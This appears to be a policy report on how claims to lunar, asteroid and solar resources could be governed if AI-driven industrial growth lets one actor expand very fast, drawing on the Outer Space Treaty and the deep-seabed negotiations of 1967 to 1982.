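# Governing claims to space resources when AI could make expansion very fast

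## What can be claimed in space, and what the Outer Space Treaty says

Space resources are the materials, energy and useful places beyond Earth, such as ice near the Moon's poles, metal in asteroids, sunlight, and the orbits satellites use. No state owns any of them, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from doing so. Several states nevertheless let their companies own what they dig up, and no agreed rule limits how much one country or company can take. This leaves open who may take what, on what terms, and who decides.

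For most of the time since 1967 the question was not urgent, because nobody could take much. It gets harder if one actor can move far faster than the rest, and advanced AI is one reason to expect that. Once AI and robots can build more AI, robots and factories with little human labour, physical production could grow very fast (an industrial explosion). Whoever reached space resources first might then take most of what is worth having before anyone had negotiated a rule about it. This report uses "first-mover capture" to mean that one actor, or a few, takes most of an unowned resource because they reached it first, and then keeps it. How much that matters depends on the resource. It matters more for something scarce, such as the only well in a desert, than for something as plentiful as the sand.

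### From a few ridges to the whole Sun

*Concentrated Lunar Resources* (Elvis, Krolikowski and Milligan, 2021) used lunar maps to show that the places people want on the Moon usually come in sets of fewer than ten, each a few kilometres across. The scarcest are the Peaks of Eternal Light, ridges and crater rims near the poles that are in sunlight nearly all the time because the Moon's axis barely tilts. They cover a few square kilometres of the Moon's 38 million. A base on one would get almost continuous solar power and avoid most of the 300-degree temperature swing between lunar day and night. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (2016), put the total area nearer one square kilometre and pointed out that a single country or company could occupy all of it.

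Raising solar panels off the ground gets them a little more sunlight. At the lunar south pole, panels 10 metres up would be lit more than 90% of the time across an area of 200 by 500 metres. Taller towers would get even more sunlight, but they would also cast long shadows over neighbours' panels because the Sun stays near the horizon.

The ice lies close by, in craters whose floors have been dark for up to 3.5 billion years. Nobody knows how much there is. Elvis and colleagues cite an estimate of perhaps a billion tons of water, about a thirty-fifth of what the Hoover Dam holds back, but call the figure highly uncertain. Instruments detect surface ice in only 3.5% of the cold craters. *The Lunar Polar Icy Regolith and Possible Moonflows* (2026) reports up to 6% water at the one spot where a satellite experiment made a hole to look for it, and treats the polar total as still unsettled. China's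 Chang'e 7 probe was to search for ice in Shackleton Crater, beside the south pole, but it missed its August 2026 launch and will not fly before 2027, as Kovac (2026) reported in *China delays ambitious Chang'e 7 mission to find water on the moon*. NASA, the American space agency, wants a settlement in the same region by 2036, and its rival China hopes to start building a base there with Russia in 2031, though neither yet knows how much ice the region holds.

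Near-Earth asteroids are more plentiful, but very few are ore, meaning material that someone could extract at a profit. ESA, the European Space Agency, listed 43,112 near-Earth asteroids on 16 November 2026. Elvis (2013), in *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?*, estimated that ten could be profitably mined for platinum-group metals. In this estimate, about 4% of near-Earth objects are of the right metallic type, half of those are rich enough, and 2.5% are easy enough to reach, which comes to one in 2,000. Elvis applied that ratio to the roughly 20,000 objects more than 100 metres across, the smallest size likely to pay for a billion-dollar mission.

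Elvis stressed that the estimate is very uncertain, and most of the uncertainty comes from the last factor. If a spacecraft can change its speed by 5.7 kilometres per second instead of 4.5, a quarter of the objects come within range and the estimate rises from ten to a hundred. Water is more common, at around 9,000 objects, but most of them are under 100 metres across and hard to find. The amount of available ore therefore depends on how good the rockets are. An actor with better rockets can reach more asteroids worth taking, and for a while may be the only one who can.

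Scarcity more or less disappears further out, in the asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter. *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun* (2026) puts the belt's mass at 2.39 × 10²¹ kilograms, give or take a fifth. That is only 0.04% of the Earth's mass, but nobody can mine the Earth's core, whereas collisions have already broken many asteroids open. If the belt is about 30% iron, as Elvis and Milligan (2019) assumed in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, it holds close to nine million times the 82 billion tonnes of iron reserves that the US Geological Survey listed for the whole Earth in 2017. However, four bodies contain 62% of the belt's mass, and whoever controlled just one of them, Ceres, would control 39%. The metal in these largest bodies is probably harder to reach, since collisions never cracked them.

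Then there is sunlight. The Sun shines in all directions, so by the time its light reaches the Earth's distance (*d*, about 150 million kilometres) it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The Earth blocks only a disc of area π*r*², where *r* is its radius, about 6,366 kilometres. Dividing one by the other:

4π*d*² ÷ π*r*² = 4 × (150,000,000 ÷ 6,366)² ≈ 2.2 billion

The Sun emits roughly two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth. Nearly all of it misses the planets and escapes into interstellar space. A civilisation that wanted more energy would find most of the solar system's supply in this light.

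A modest lander could take a polar ridge with roughly today's technology, but taking a large share of the belt, or of the Sun's output, would need an industrial base that nobody has. How soon somebody might have one depends on growth rates. Elvis and Milligan calculated that a space economy growing at 3.5% a year would need 400 years to reach one-eighth of the belt's iron. Faster growth would leave less time to write rules.

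### Three legal conditions

Lawyers distinguish several conditions that a resource outside any state's territory can be in, and three matter for space.

Something that nobody owns can be open to the first taker, a status called *res nullius* (Latin for "nobody's thing"). A fish in the open sea, for example, belongs to nobody until it is caught by somebody, who then owns it.

Something can be *res communis*, which means that everyone may use it but no one can own it. The open sea works this way as a route for ships. A ferry company may cross it every day for a century without gaining ownership of any of the water.

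Or it can have joint owners. The people who own the flats in a building often own its roof together. None of them may rent the roof to a phone company alone; they have to agree on it, and they split the rent. The common heritage of mankind is joint ownership by humanity as a whole, which should manage the resource together and share its benefits. Unlike the other two conditions, joint ownership needs a body to act for the owners, as an owners' association does for a building.

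The advantage of speed depends on which of the three arrangements applies. Where the first taker owns, the fastest actor gets legal ownership. Where everyone may use and no one may own, the fastest actor still does well, because it can't hold title to the best site but doesn't have to leave it. Joint ownership is the only one of the three under which arriving first confers no rights, provided that the association exists and people obey it.

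The sea appears twice in those examples because two conditions can hold in one place. The water is open to everyone, but fish belong to whoever catches them. Governments now disagree about whether extraction is appropriation, which is roughly a dispute over whether lunar ice is more like the fish or the water. The Antarctic, high-seas and seabed regimes do not all suggest the same approach, and *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026) looks to a United Nations working group to clarify which parts of them, if any, belong in rules for the Moon.

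### The treaty's articles

The Outer Space Treaty, whose formal title begins *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, opened for signature on 27 January 1967. It had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025).

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could both put nuclear weapons into orbit, and fear of an arms race there drove the negotiations, according to Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation*. Agreeing not to claim territory on the Moon as well was presumably easy, since nobody could mine it or had even stood on it.

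Under Article I, every state is free to explore and use outer space on a basis of equality and to go to all areas of celestial bodies. States must do so "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", rich or poor, and exploration and use are "the province of all mankind". The treaty sets no percentage, creates no fund and provides no procedure for requesting a share, although a developing country might reasonably read this language as promising one. "Province of all mankind" therefore falls well short of common heritage as defined above, since the drafters created neither a joint owner nor a manager. In practice, the freedom to explore and use space has had more effect than the requirement to benefit all countries.

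Article II bars states from appropriating outer space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Neither planting a flag nor mining continuously for fifty years would therefore make a site a state's territory. Elvis and colleagues read the ban as covering private appropriation by implication. They reject the long-standing idea that companies are exempt because the article bars only "national" appropriation.

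Article VI is the best support for their reading. It makes states internationally responsible for what their companies and agencies do in space, and it requires companies to have "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. So a company cannot lawfully mine in space unless a government is responsible for it. The weakness is that each government licenses and supervises its own miners, so a state that wants its companies to succeed also judges whether they have gone too far.

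Under Article VIII, a state keeps jurisdiction over objects on its registry, and the owner of a launched object still owns it in space, on the Moon or back on Earth. This includes objects "landed or constructed on a celestial body", by which the drafters probably meant something like a hut assembled from parts brought up on a rocket. It is unclear whether the article also covers a factory whose walls, machines and solar panels were all made from lunar rock, because it concerns "objects launched into outer space" and such a factory was never launched. If the factory is covered, actors could come to own the ground's contents by turning them into equipment. If it isn't, nobody has settled who owns the factory. This hardly mattered in 1967, but it matters a great deal to any actor planning to grow by building more equipment from local material.

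Under Article IX, states must act "with due regard to the corresponding interests" of other states. A state that expects its activity to cause potentially harmful interference must consult before going ahead, and a state that fears interference may request a consultation. After the consultation, the state planning the activity can proceed even if another objects, and the treaty provides no court or arbitrator to hear the complaint.

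Elvis and colleagues use a thought experiment to explore how much control a country could gain under these articles without claiming territory. The country lays a wire about 100 metres long along a sunlit polar ridge on the Moon and uses it as a radio telescope to watch the Sun without interruption. The science is real, but any machine that comes near spoils the data with electrical noise or knocks over the posts. Article XII opens every installation on the Moon to visitors from other parties to the treaty, but they must give notice and take the greatest precautions to avoid interfering with normal operations. Because any visit would interfere with the telescope, the country can keep others away by asking them to respect their obligations, without ever claiming sovereignty. It ends up, in the researchers' words, with "everything that matters in terms of appropriation and effective control".

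There are decent replies to this argument. Article II specifically bars appropriation by occupation, Article I guarantees access to all areas, and a tribunal might recognize that an experiment's real purpose was to hold the ridge. Elvis and colleagues grant that someone who thinks the law always has one right answer will deny that any loophole exists. But no tribunal is in place to give that answer, so the burden of challenging a wire already on the ridge falls on whoever arrives second.

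### What the treaty leaves out

The Outer Space Treaty has rules for celestial bodies and launched objects, but none for extracted material, such as ice that someone has mined and stored in a tank.

The treaty also has no rule on quantity. As far as the text goes, a state may take a bucketful or most of an asteroid without triggering any new duty. It may not even have to disclose the amount, because Article XI requires states to report the nature, locations and results of their activities only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves plenty of room for secrecy. Sunlight is the extreme case. A collector in orbit around the Sun is a launched object and belongs to its owner under Article VIII. Ten million collectors could take a great deal of light that would otherwise have reached someone further out, and the closest the treaty comes to restricting this is the duty of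 due regard.

Article I contains language on sharing, but no mechanism puts it into practice. There is also no international licensing body to grant sites, keep a register of who is mining where, collect fees, or turn down applicants.

Amending the treaty to fill these gaps would be slow, and the states that matter most could opt out. Under Article XV an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so a majority could vote for a cap on extraction and the one state able to exceed the cap could decline to join. A party can also leave the treaty on a year's notice under Article XVI. The other route is a new agreement through COPUOS, the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which works by consensus, so any determined member can block it. In April 2026, according to a United Nations transcript titled *Outer Space*, the American delegate to the COPUOS legal subcommittee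 called the existing framework effective and said, "We do not need further legally binding agreements".

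## How AI could turn a short lead into lasting control of space resources

Taking ten years to negotiate a treaty does little harm if hardly anyone can mine in space during that time. Advanced AI could make the delay more harmful by bringing large-scale extraction forward. It could also make a head start of a year or two matter far more than it does today, so that whoever led when large-scale extraction began would still lead long afterwards.

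### From automated research to factories that build factories

AI can help build its successors, because improving AI is mostly a matter of writing programs and running experiments, and AI can do more and more of both. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, whether this process speeds up depends on whether doubling the effort put into algorithms, with the same number of chips, makes the algorithms at least twice as good. If it does, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, who improve the algorithms again, and progress accelerates until something else runs short. If it doesn't, each round of improvement adds less than the one before. Estimates from past research are consistent with either outcome, but leave a good chance that progress would accelerate.

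Mining an asteroid takes physical work, not just better algorithms. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost.) People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so machines can already do skilled physical work when a competent person controls them. Robots would not be very expensive, either. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of nonstop work.

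If robots could do the work people do now, factories could build more factories. Today a country would gain little by doubling its number of factories, because it wouldn't have enough people to work in them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. An economy that could manufacture robot workers could put far more of its output into growth.

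Waste heat would eventually limit growth on Earth. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Averaged over the Earth's surface, that is about 0.04 watts per square metre. Six doublings would raise it to 2.5 watts, which is close to the net warming effect of everything people have added to the atmosphere so far. Those doublings would take about two centuries if energy use grew at 2% a year, but only six years if it doubled every year. Solar panels on the ground would delay the problem, because much of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need land.

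Industry in space would have room to grow and could release its heat away from Earth. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) write that certain Earth orbits also offer five to seven times as much usable solar energy per square metre as the ground. They expect that if industry keeps growing, there will eventually be more of it off the Earth than on it. The space industry is still only about 0.6% of the world economy, according to a figure cited by Forethought (2026), an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI. Much of that comes from services such as communications and navigation.

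### How fast output could double

The best-grounded estimate, by Binder, is that physical output could double roughly once a year if robots replaced workers. It currently doubles every few decades. Binder used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, such as how much electricity goes into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder applied the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy of this kind could expand.

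Less favourable assumptions slow this growth only slightly. With construction delays included, output still doubles in well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months, and one that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips makes little difference, because they are a small part of the total. Factories designed for robots could presumably grow faster than those in the 2017 tables, which were designed around human workers.

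The first few years would be slower because there are hardly any autonomous robots today and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have also studied the industrial explosion. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson estimates that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AGI. He later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible than before, since the AI directing the work might by then be well beyond the first AGI. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, divides the process into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce without them, and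 finally machines build things with atomic precision. The case for doubling in weeks depends on atomically precise machines, which nobody has. Bacteria are evidence that such fast doubling is physically possible, since they can double in under an hour, and Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, looks at the fastest-replicating organisms for this reason. However, bacteria don't have to make computer chips, as a self-replicating industry would.

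Estimates for space are older and rougher. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated how long machines would take to dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun, with each batch of collectors powering the mining of material for the next. They allowed five years to turn mined material into working collectors, and found that the mining would take 31 years and the whole job about 36. The calculation left out the resources needed to refine the material and build the infrastructure. That is a large omission, though five years is slow for machines that double every year.

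The doubling time strongly affects how long a space industry would take to grow. Mercury has a mass of about 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. An industry weighing a million tonnes would have to double 48 times to match it, which would take 48 years if it doubled every year, or four years if it doubled every month.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the machines dig up 99% of the material in the last four years of mining. Any industry whose extraction doubles at a steady rate takes about half of its total in the final doubling time. A government that waited until extraction looked large would have very little time left to act.

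### What a two-year lead is worth

Suppose two actors grow at the same rate from the same starting size, but one starts *L* years earlier. If capacity doubles every *T* years, the leader has had time for *L*/*T* more doublings, so it has 2^(*L*/*T*) times the follower's capacity. If each then claims resources in proportion to its capacity:

leader's share = 2^(*L*/*T*) ÷ (1 + 2^(*L*/*T*))

If capacity doubles every 20 years, a leader with a two-year lead has only 1.07 times the follower's capacity and gets 52% of the resources. If capacity doubles every year, the leader has four times as much and gets 80%, and if it doubles every six months, the leader has sixteen times as much and gets 94%.

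| Doubling time | Leader's share with a six-month lead | Leader's share with a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 50% | 52% |
| 4 years | 52% | 59% |
| 2 years | 54% | 67% |
| 1 year | 59% | 80% |
| 6 months | 67% | 94% |
| 1 month | 98% | over 99.99% |

How much a lead matters depends only on its length relative to the economy's doubling time. A country that is two years behind loses almost nothing if the economy grows as it does today, but nearly everything if it doubles every month.

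The example assumes that both actors put the same fraction of their capacity into space. If the leader put in 10% and the follower 40%, a fourfold advantage would disappear and they would split the resources evenly. The example also assumes that the resource is large enough that most of it is still unclaimed when the follower arrives. That is reasonable for asteroid metal or sunlight, but not for the sunlit ridges at the Moon's poles, where even a slow-growing leader could take the whole site by arriving first.

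If growth accelerates, the leader's share of total output rises even though its lead in time stays the same. Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which an economy grows faster the bigger it is: *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* sets the pace. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 1.5 and initially grows at 15% a year, while the follower starts with 1 and initially grows at 10%, so *k* is 0.1. The leader begins with 60% of the total. After five years it has 6 to the follower's 2, or 75%. After six years it has 15 to 2.5, or 86%, and after six and a half years it has 95%. The follower is three years and four months behind throughout. Taken literally, the equation gives the leader infinite output soon afterwards, so in practice growth must stop following it before then.

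Whether a short lead lasts depends largely on what stops the leader's growth. If the limit is technological, the follower reaches the same level a few years later. If growth stops because all the resources, such as asteroids, are taken, the follower can't catch up even by copying the leader's factories.

Trade changes the sums too, because the follower can buy the leader's machines and grow with them.

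### Outgrowing rivals without fighting

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that a country or company could use a temporary technological lead to take unowned resources in the solar system, and could then outgrow and dominate its rivals without military action. The Sun's total output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an actor that held most of it would have far more energy than a rival that held the whole of the Earth. If an actor doubled its energy use every year, it would take 31 years to go from using all the Earth's sunlight to using all of the Sun's output. Its rivals would keep their territory and armies, but they might struggle to show that it had broken any rule, since the Outer Space Treaty doesn't limit the quantity of resources an actor can take. MacAskill therefore wants restrictions on such claims.

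Davidson asks whether a country could first get that far ahead on Earth. If the largest economy grows fastest, it should eventually make up almost all of the world economy. The first obstacle is trade. When countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States has only about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Davidson thinks an AI lead could plausibly take the United States past half on its own, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution, and that a Chinese lead could do the same for China.

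No country makes everything it needs, though, and semiconductor production in particular depends on many countries. Davidson replies that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. An economy that doubled every year would recover from that loss in about 19 months. The leader might never have to stop trading, since a credible threat to do so would get it better terms.

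Davidson regards copying as the strongest objection. Discovering a technology is slow, but once it exists others can buy it, take it apart or steal it. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph showing how performance rose with computing time, made similar systems much easier to build. Companies also have a commercial reason to spread new technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make a lot of money by, for example, telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots and the next generation would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its companies badly wanted to make.

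A commenter on *LessWrong*'s copy of the article, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, disagreed, arguing that leaks would stop once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could get a job there. Even a small nation could then outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Relying on AI researchers would address theft from laboratories, but not the copying of products on sale, such as German robots. A leader that sells its products will find it hard to keep them secret, and one that doesn't will give up much of the revenue.

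Members of a bloc that outgrew everyone else might also worry that some of them would later be left behind in the same way. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this worry would deter a single country, whose government could stop it from splitting, or a bloc with a shared ideology.

Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A company would be better coordinated than a country but would start much further behind. If it acquired $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Governments would notice such growth, and Davidson thinks machinery probably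 would not multiply that fast soon after AGI.

A country could use space resources to make a temporary lead permanent. A country with 60% of world output may get only 60% of space resources, which wouldn't increase its share. But suppose better technology has temporarily given it 90% of world output. Without space, the others eventually catch up. If it claims 90% of the solar system while it is ahead, it keeps that 90% after they have caught up on technology, even if it never had a special advantage in space.

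Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention by other countries. This is a large omission, because countries that could see themselves becoming irrelevant would have strong reason to intervene while they still could.

### Who can get to orbit

Until machines can make most of what they need in space, everything has to come from Earth, and launch capacity is already very concentrated. SpaceX carried about 75% of everything people sent into space in 2025, according to Alessio Terzi and colleagues at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026). They compare SpaceX with the East India Company, which carried around 72% of the tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s, when it ruled India. Contrary Research's *Breaking down the orbital launch market* puts SpaceX's share of mass sent to orbit higher, at 84% as of July 2025.

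The American share of launch capacity could rise further. In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a podcast from November, Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its very large reusable rocket, is flying. Going from 84% to 99% would take about nineteen times as much American capacity if other countries' capacity stayed the same. Falling launch prices are part of the case for expecting that much growth. Contrary Research, citing SpaceX's 2026 stock-market filing, gives a historical average of about $18,500 to put a kilogram in orbit, compared with roughly $2,700 on the first Falcon 9 and $1,400 on Falcon Heavy. SpaceX believes Starship could bring this down to $185 or less.

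Starship's delays make the schedule hard to believe. In April, *Starship or Plateau* (Patton, 2026) reported that the rocket's orbital debut had already slipped three times that year, while investors were valuing companies as though its expected launch prices were already available. Orbital data centres, for instance, need launch costs near $100 per kilogram, according to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*. SpaceX was still preparing for a first orbital attempt in late September, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Starship Flight 14* (2026).

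Competitors are also building big rockets, including Long March 9 and 10 in China and New Glenn from the American company Blue Origin (The Aerospace Corporation, 2026). New Glenn would reduce SpaceX's share but not America's, so whether the 99% figure holds depends mostly on China. A rival with 1% of capacity would need between six and seven doublings to match a leader whose capacity didn't grow. That would take decades at an ordinary pace, but only about three years if its rocket factories doubled their output every six months.

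Parrack and Davidson also discuss how a leader could use the time. It could occupy scarce orbital slots and gain experience with robots that work in space. It would also have more chances to iterate. For example, it could send a mining robot and, if it broke, send a better one while its rival was still waiting for a first launch. Once the leader's robots could make equipment from lunar or asteroid material, it would no longer have to launch that mass from Earth, whereas a follower would still be paying to launch every kilogram.

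Some of these advantages would probably last longer than others. Engineering experience spreads to rivals, as other technology does. An orbit stays occupied for as long as the owner replaces its satellites. Local production could matter most. A rival with more factories can overcome a lead in rockets, but local production turns that lead into one in industrial growth, which is harder to overcome.

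Parrack and Davidson ask whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. It might for a while. If China had four times America's industrial capacity but a hundredth of its launch capacity, the United States would still put far more into orbit. That advantage would last only until China switched some of its factories to making rockets, so much would depend on whether American machines had started reproducing in space by then.

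A leader could also try to keep others out. Stone and colleagues distinguish between occupying the best places, which only makes entry more expensive, and denying access by force. Taking the best orbits and lunar sites would add $49–73 billion to the cost of a rival's trillion-dollar space industry, or about 5–7%. No government that believed the future was at stake would be deterred by that. Force, if it worked, would be far more effective, but rivals could fight back in space or threaten war on Earth, and the leader would have to keep denying them access until its own industry had grown.

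### Evidence from AI research and robotics

All of this depends on AI that can replace human labour, and the evidence on how close that is remains mixed. In August 2026 Binder wrote that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. In a November essay published by Forethought, James Tillman attributes a speed-up in AI progress mainly to models that spend more computing time on each task. Some newer models keep improving when given far more computing per task than they used in training. Tillman expects this to speed up the most impressive capabilities further, because a company could then put enormous computing power into a single valuable problem, such as finding a more efficient learning algorithm.

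However, writing the code is only part of research, and a speed-up that comes from spending more on computing isn't the self-reinforcing loop that the argument depends on. Binder also reported failing to automate Binder's own job, and judged that the systems of August 2026 were some way short of AGI.

Robotics has further to go. The methods that worked for language and images also work for handling objects, and robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Hardware is also getting cheaper. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. But running a smelter is much harder than folding laundry, and running one in a vacuum on an asteroid that nobody can visit to make repairs is harder still.

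Economic history is another reason for doubt. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, includes the observation that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers transformed the material world in that time, yet they barely show up on a chart of growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up significantly. The usual reply is that earlier machines made workers more productive but couldn't make more workers. That is a real difference, and if robots eventually replace nearly all physical labour, which they have not yet done, the past century may be a poor guide.

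Production could still grow greatly even if some tasks always needed people. Binder points out that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, moving everybody into those jobs would let production grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Regulation could slow this growth, but a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than one that didn't, so restraint would last only if nearly every country exercised it.

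### Earth may settle it first

A fast industrial explosion would begin on Earth, where the factories, mines and power stations already are. If industrial capacity doubled every year, a leader with a two-year head start would have four times its follower's capacity well before either had much industry in space. A leader that wanted to dominate might not need to leave Earth. The balance of power on Earth would then carry over into space, and rules for asteroids would matter much less than rules for AI and robots.

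Whether it happens this way depends on how soon limits on Earth constrain growth. If governments held back industry on Earth because of heat, land use or unemployment, growth could move to space while several countries were still in contention. Otherwise, there might be years of very fast growth on Earth first.

Expansion in space could also be much slower than the doubling times suggest. Binder's annual figure comes from an economy of 402 industries that supply one another by road, rail and pipe. A space industry would have to reproduce most of them or keep importing parts, and chips would probably be among the last things it could make. Raw materials are less of an obstacle on Earth, where mining is only about 1% of output, but nobody has refined an asteroid, so the cost of doing so is unknown.

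Even very capable AI couldn't entirely eliminate the time needed to test equipment in space. NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe left for the asteroid Bennu in 2016 and brought back about 120 grams of it in 2023. Better rockets would shorten the trip, and many machines could be tested at once, but an actor that has to wait a year to learn whether its equipment works can't redesign it every month. If these delays mean the first space factories take five years to double, an actor with a two-year lead over a rival growing at the same rate would hold 57% of their combined capacity.

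Stone and colleagues give about a 10% chance that space gives nobody a decisive edge and reflects the balance of power on Earth. They put 85% on a first mover gaining a big lead that a well-resourced follower could still recover from, and 5% on a lead that allows complete domination. These are judgements, and nobody has a track record of forecasting such things. Even the 85% case is awkward for anyone writing rules, because a follower with the resources to recover is likely to be another great power. Most countries have no launch industry and would be well behind both the leader and the follower.

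## The deep seabed, 1967 to 1982: negotiating a regime to share minerals

In the 1960s the deep seabed was in much the same position as space resources are now. Most of it lay outside every state's territory, only a few countries had any prospect of mining it, and experts expected mining to start soon. Governments spent the years from 1967 to 1982 writing detailed rules for sharing its minerals before anyone had mined them commercially. The United States, whose companies were among the most advanced in seabed mining, then voted against the resulting treaty.

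### The nodules and Arvid Pardo's proposal

Manganese nodules attracted the most attention of the seabed minerals. They are lumps of rock that look like potatoes and contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. They lie loose on the seabed, commonly 1,500 to 6,000 metres down. Scientists had known about them for nearly a century, but commercial interest grew after John Mero, an American mining engineer, published a book on ocean minerals in 1965. Mero estimated that the nodules of the Pacific alone held 14.7 billion tons of nickel, enough for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, compared with 100 years for known reserves on land. He put the cost of mining, shipping and processing a ton of nodules at about $28.50, and the value of the metal in it at $40 to $100.

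Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, used these figures in a speech on 1 November 1967 (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 1515th Meeting*, 1967). Pardo thought commercial mining was imminent and that existing law would reward whoever got there first. Under a 1958 convention, a coastal state's rights over its continental shelf extended to a depth of 200 metres, or further if it could exploit the seabed beyond that. A country with better machines could therefore claim more seabed. Pardo predicted a scramble larger than the colonial one for Africa and Asia, in which "the strong would get stronger, the rich richer". He thought a country might even use control of the ocean floor to gain nearly unbreakable dominance over the rest of the world.

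An American congressman had already asked what the hurry was, arguing that existing law was reasonable and that new legal barriers would deter investors before anyone had developed the technology. Pardo replied that governments should at least consider international control before events became irreversible. In 2026, the American delegate to COPUOS took a position similar to the congressman's when declining to negotiate new binding rules for space.

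Pardo proposed instead to make the seabed the common heritage of mankind. A conference of lawyers had already applied the phrase to the high seas that July, but Pardo attached a programme to it. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, a campaigner for international ocean government, summarised the programme in the introduction to Pardo's *The Common Heritage* (1975). The General Assembly would declare the principle, and governments would then negotiate a treaty that fixed the boundary of the international seabed and created an organisation to manage its wealth for everyone.

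The mining forecasts were badly wrong. *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), from RIFS, a sustainability institute in Potsdam, reported in August 2026 that the International Seabed Authority had not authorised any mining and was still negotiating the rules for it. The negotiators of the 1970s therefore had far more time than they expected, and their rules have never had to restrain a company that was mining.

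### A moratorium and a declaration

The General Assembly set up a committee of 35 states to study Pardo's proposal, and by 1973 it had 91 members. In the meantime, nothing stopped a company from mining. The UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969), better known as the moratorium resolution, called on states and companies not to exploit the international seabed until a treaty existed, and denied recognition to any claim there. It passed that December by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. Developing countries supplied most of the votes in favour. The United States, the Soviet Union and most other industrial countries voted against.

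This was a poor result for a freeze, because the states that opposed it were the ones that might have mined. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so those states could lawfully ignore it. The resolution also did not fix the boundary of the area it covered. A coastal state that wanted to mine further out could claim the site as part of its own continental shelf, and a freeze on the international seabed gave it another reason to do so.

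A year later, on 17 December 1970, the Assembly adopted the much broader Declaration of Principles (UN General Assembly, 1970), which made the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources the common heritage of mankind. The vote was 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, mainly from the Soviet bloc. The Assembly also recognised that the law of the high seas had no substantive rules for exploiting seabed minerals. This weakened the argument that nodules, like fish, were free for anyone to take.

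The declaration was easier to support because it left open what common heritage required. Developing states held that nobody could mine until there was an international regime. The United States, which had voted for the declaration, held that mining could go ahead in the meantime. In 1974 an American company, Deepsea Ventures, sent the State Department a claim to exclusive mining rights over 60,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor. The department replied that it did not grant or recognise such rights. This gave the industry a reason to want a treaty, since the company could not get secure title even from its own government.

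### Who would do the mining

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea ran from December 1973 to 1982. It dealt with almost every ocean issue, including fishing, pollution and the passage of warships through straits, so a country could concede on one in return for gains on another. The main dispute about the seabed was who would mine it. Developing states wanted the new Authority to do the mining itself, or at least to choose its partners and set their terms. Industrial states wanted a licensing office that had to give a site to any company that met published conditions.

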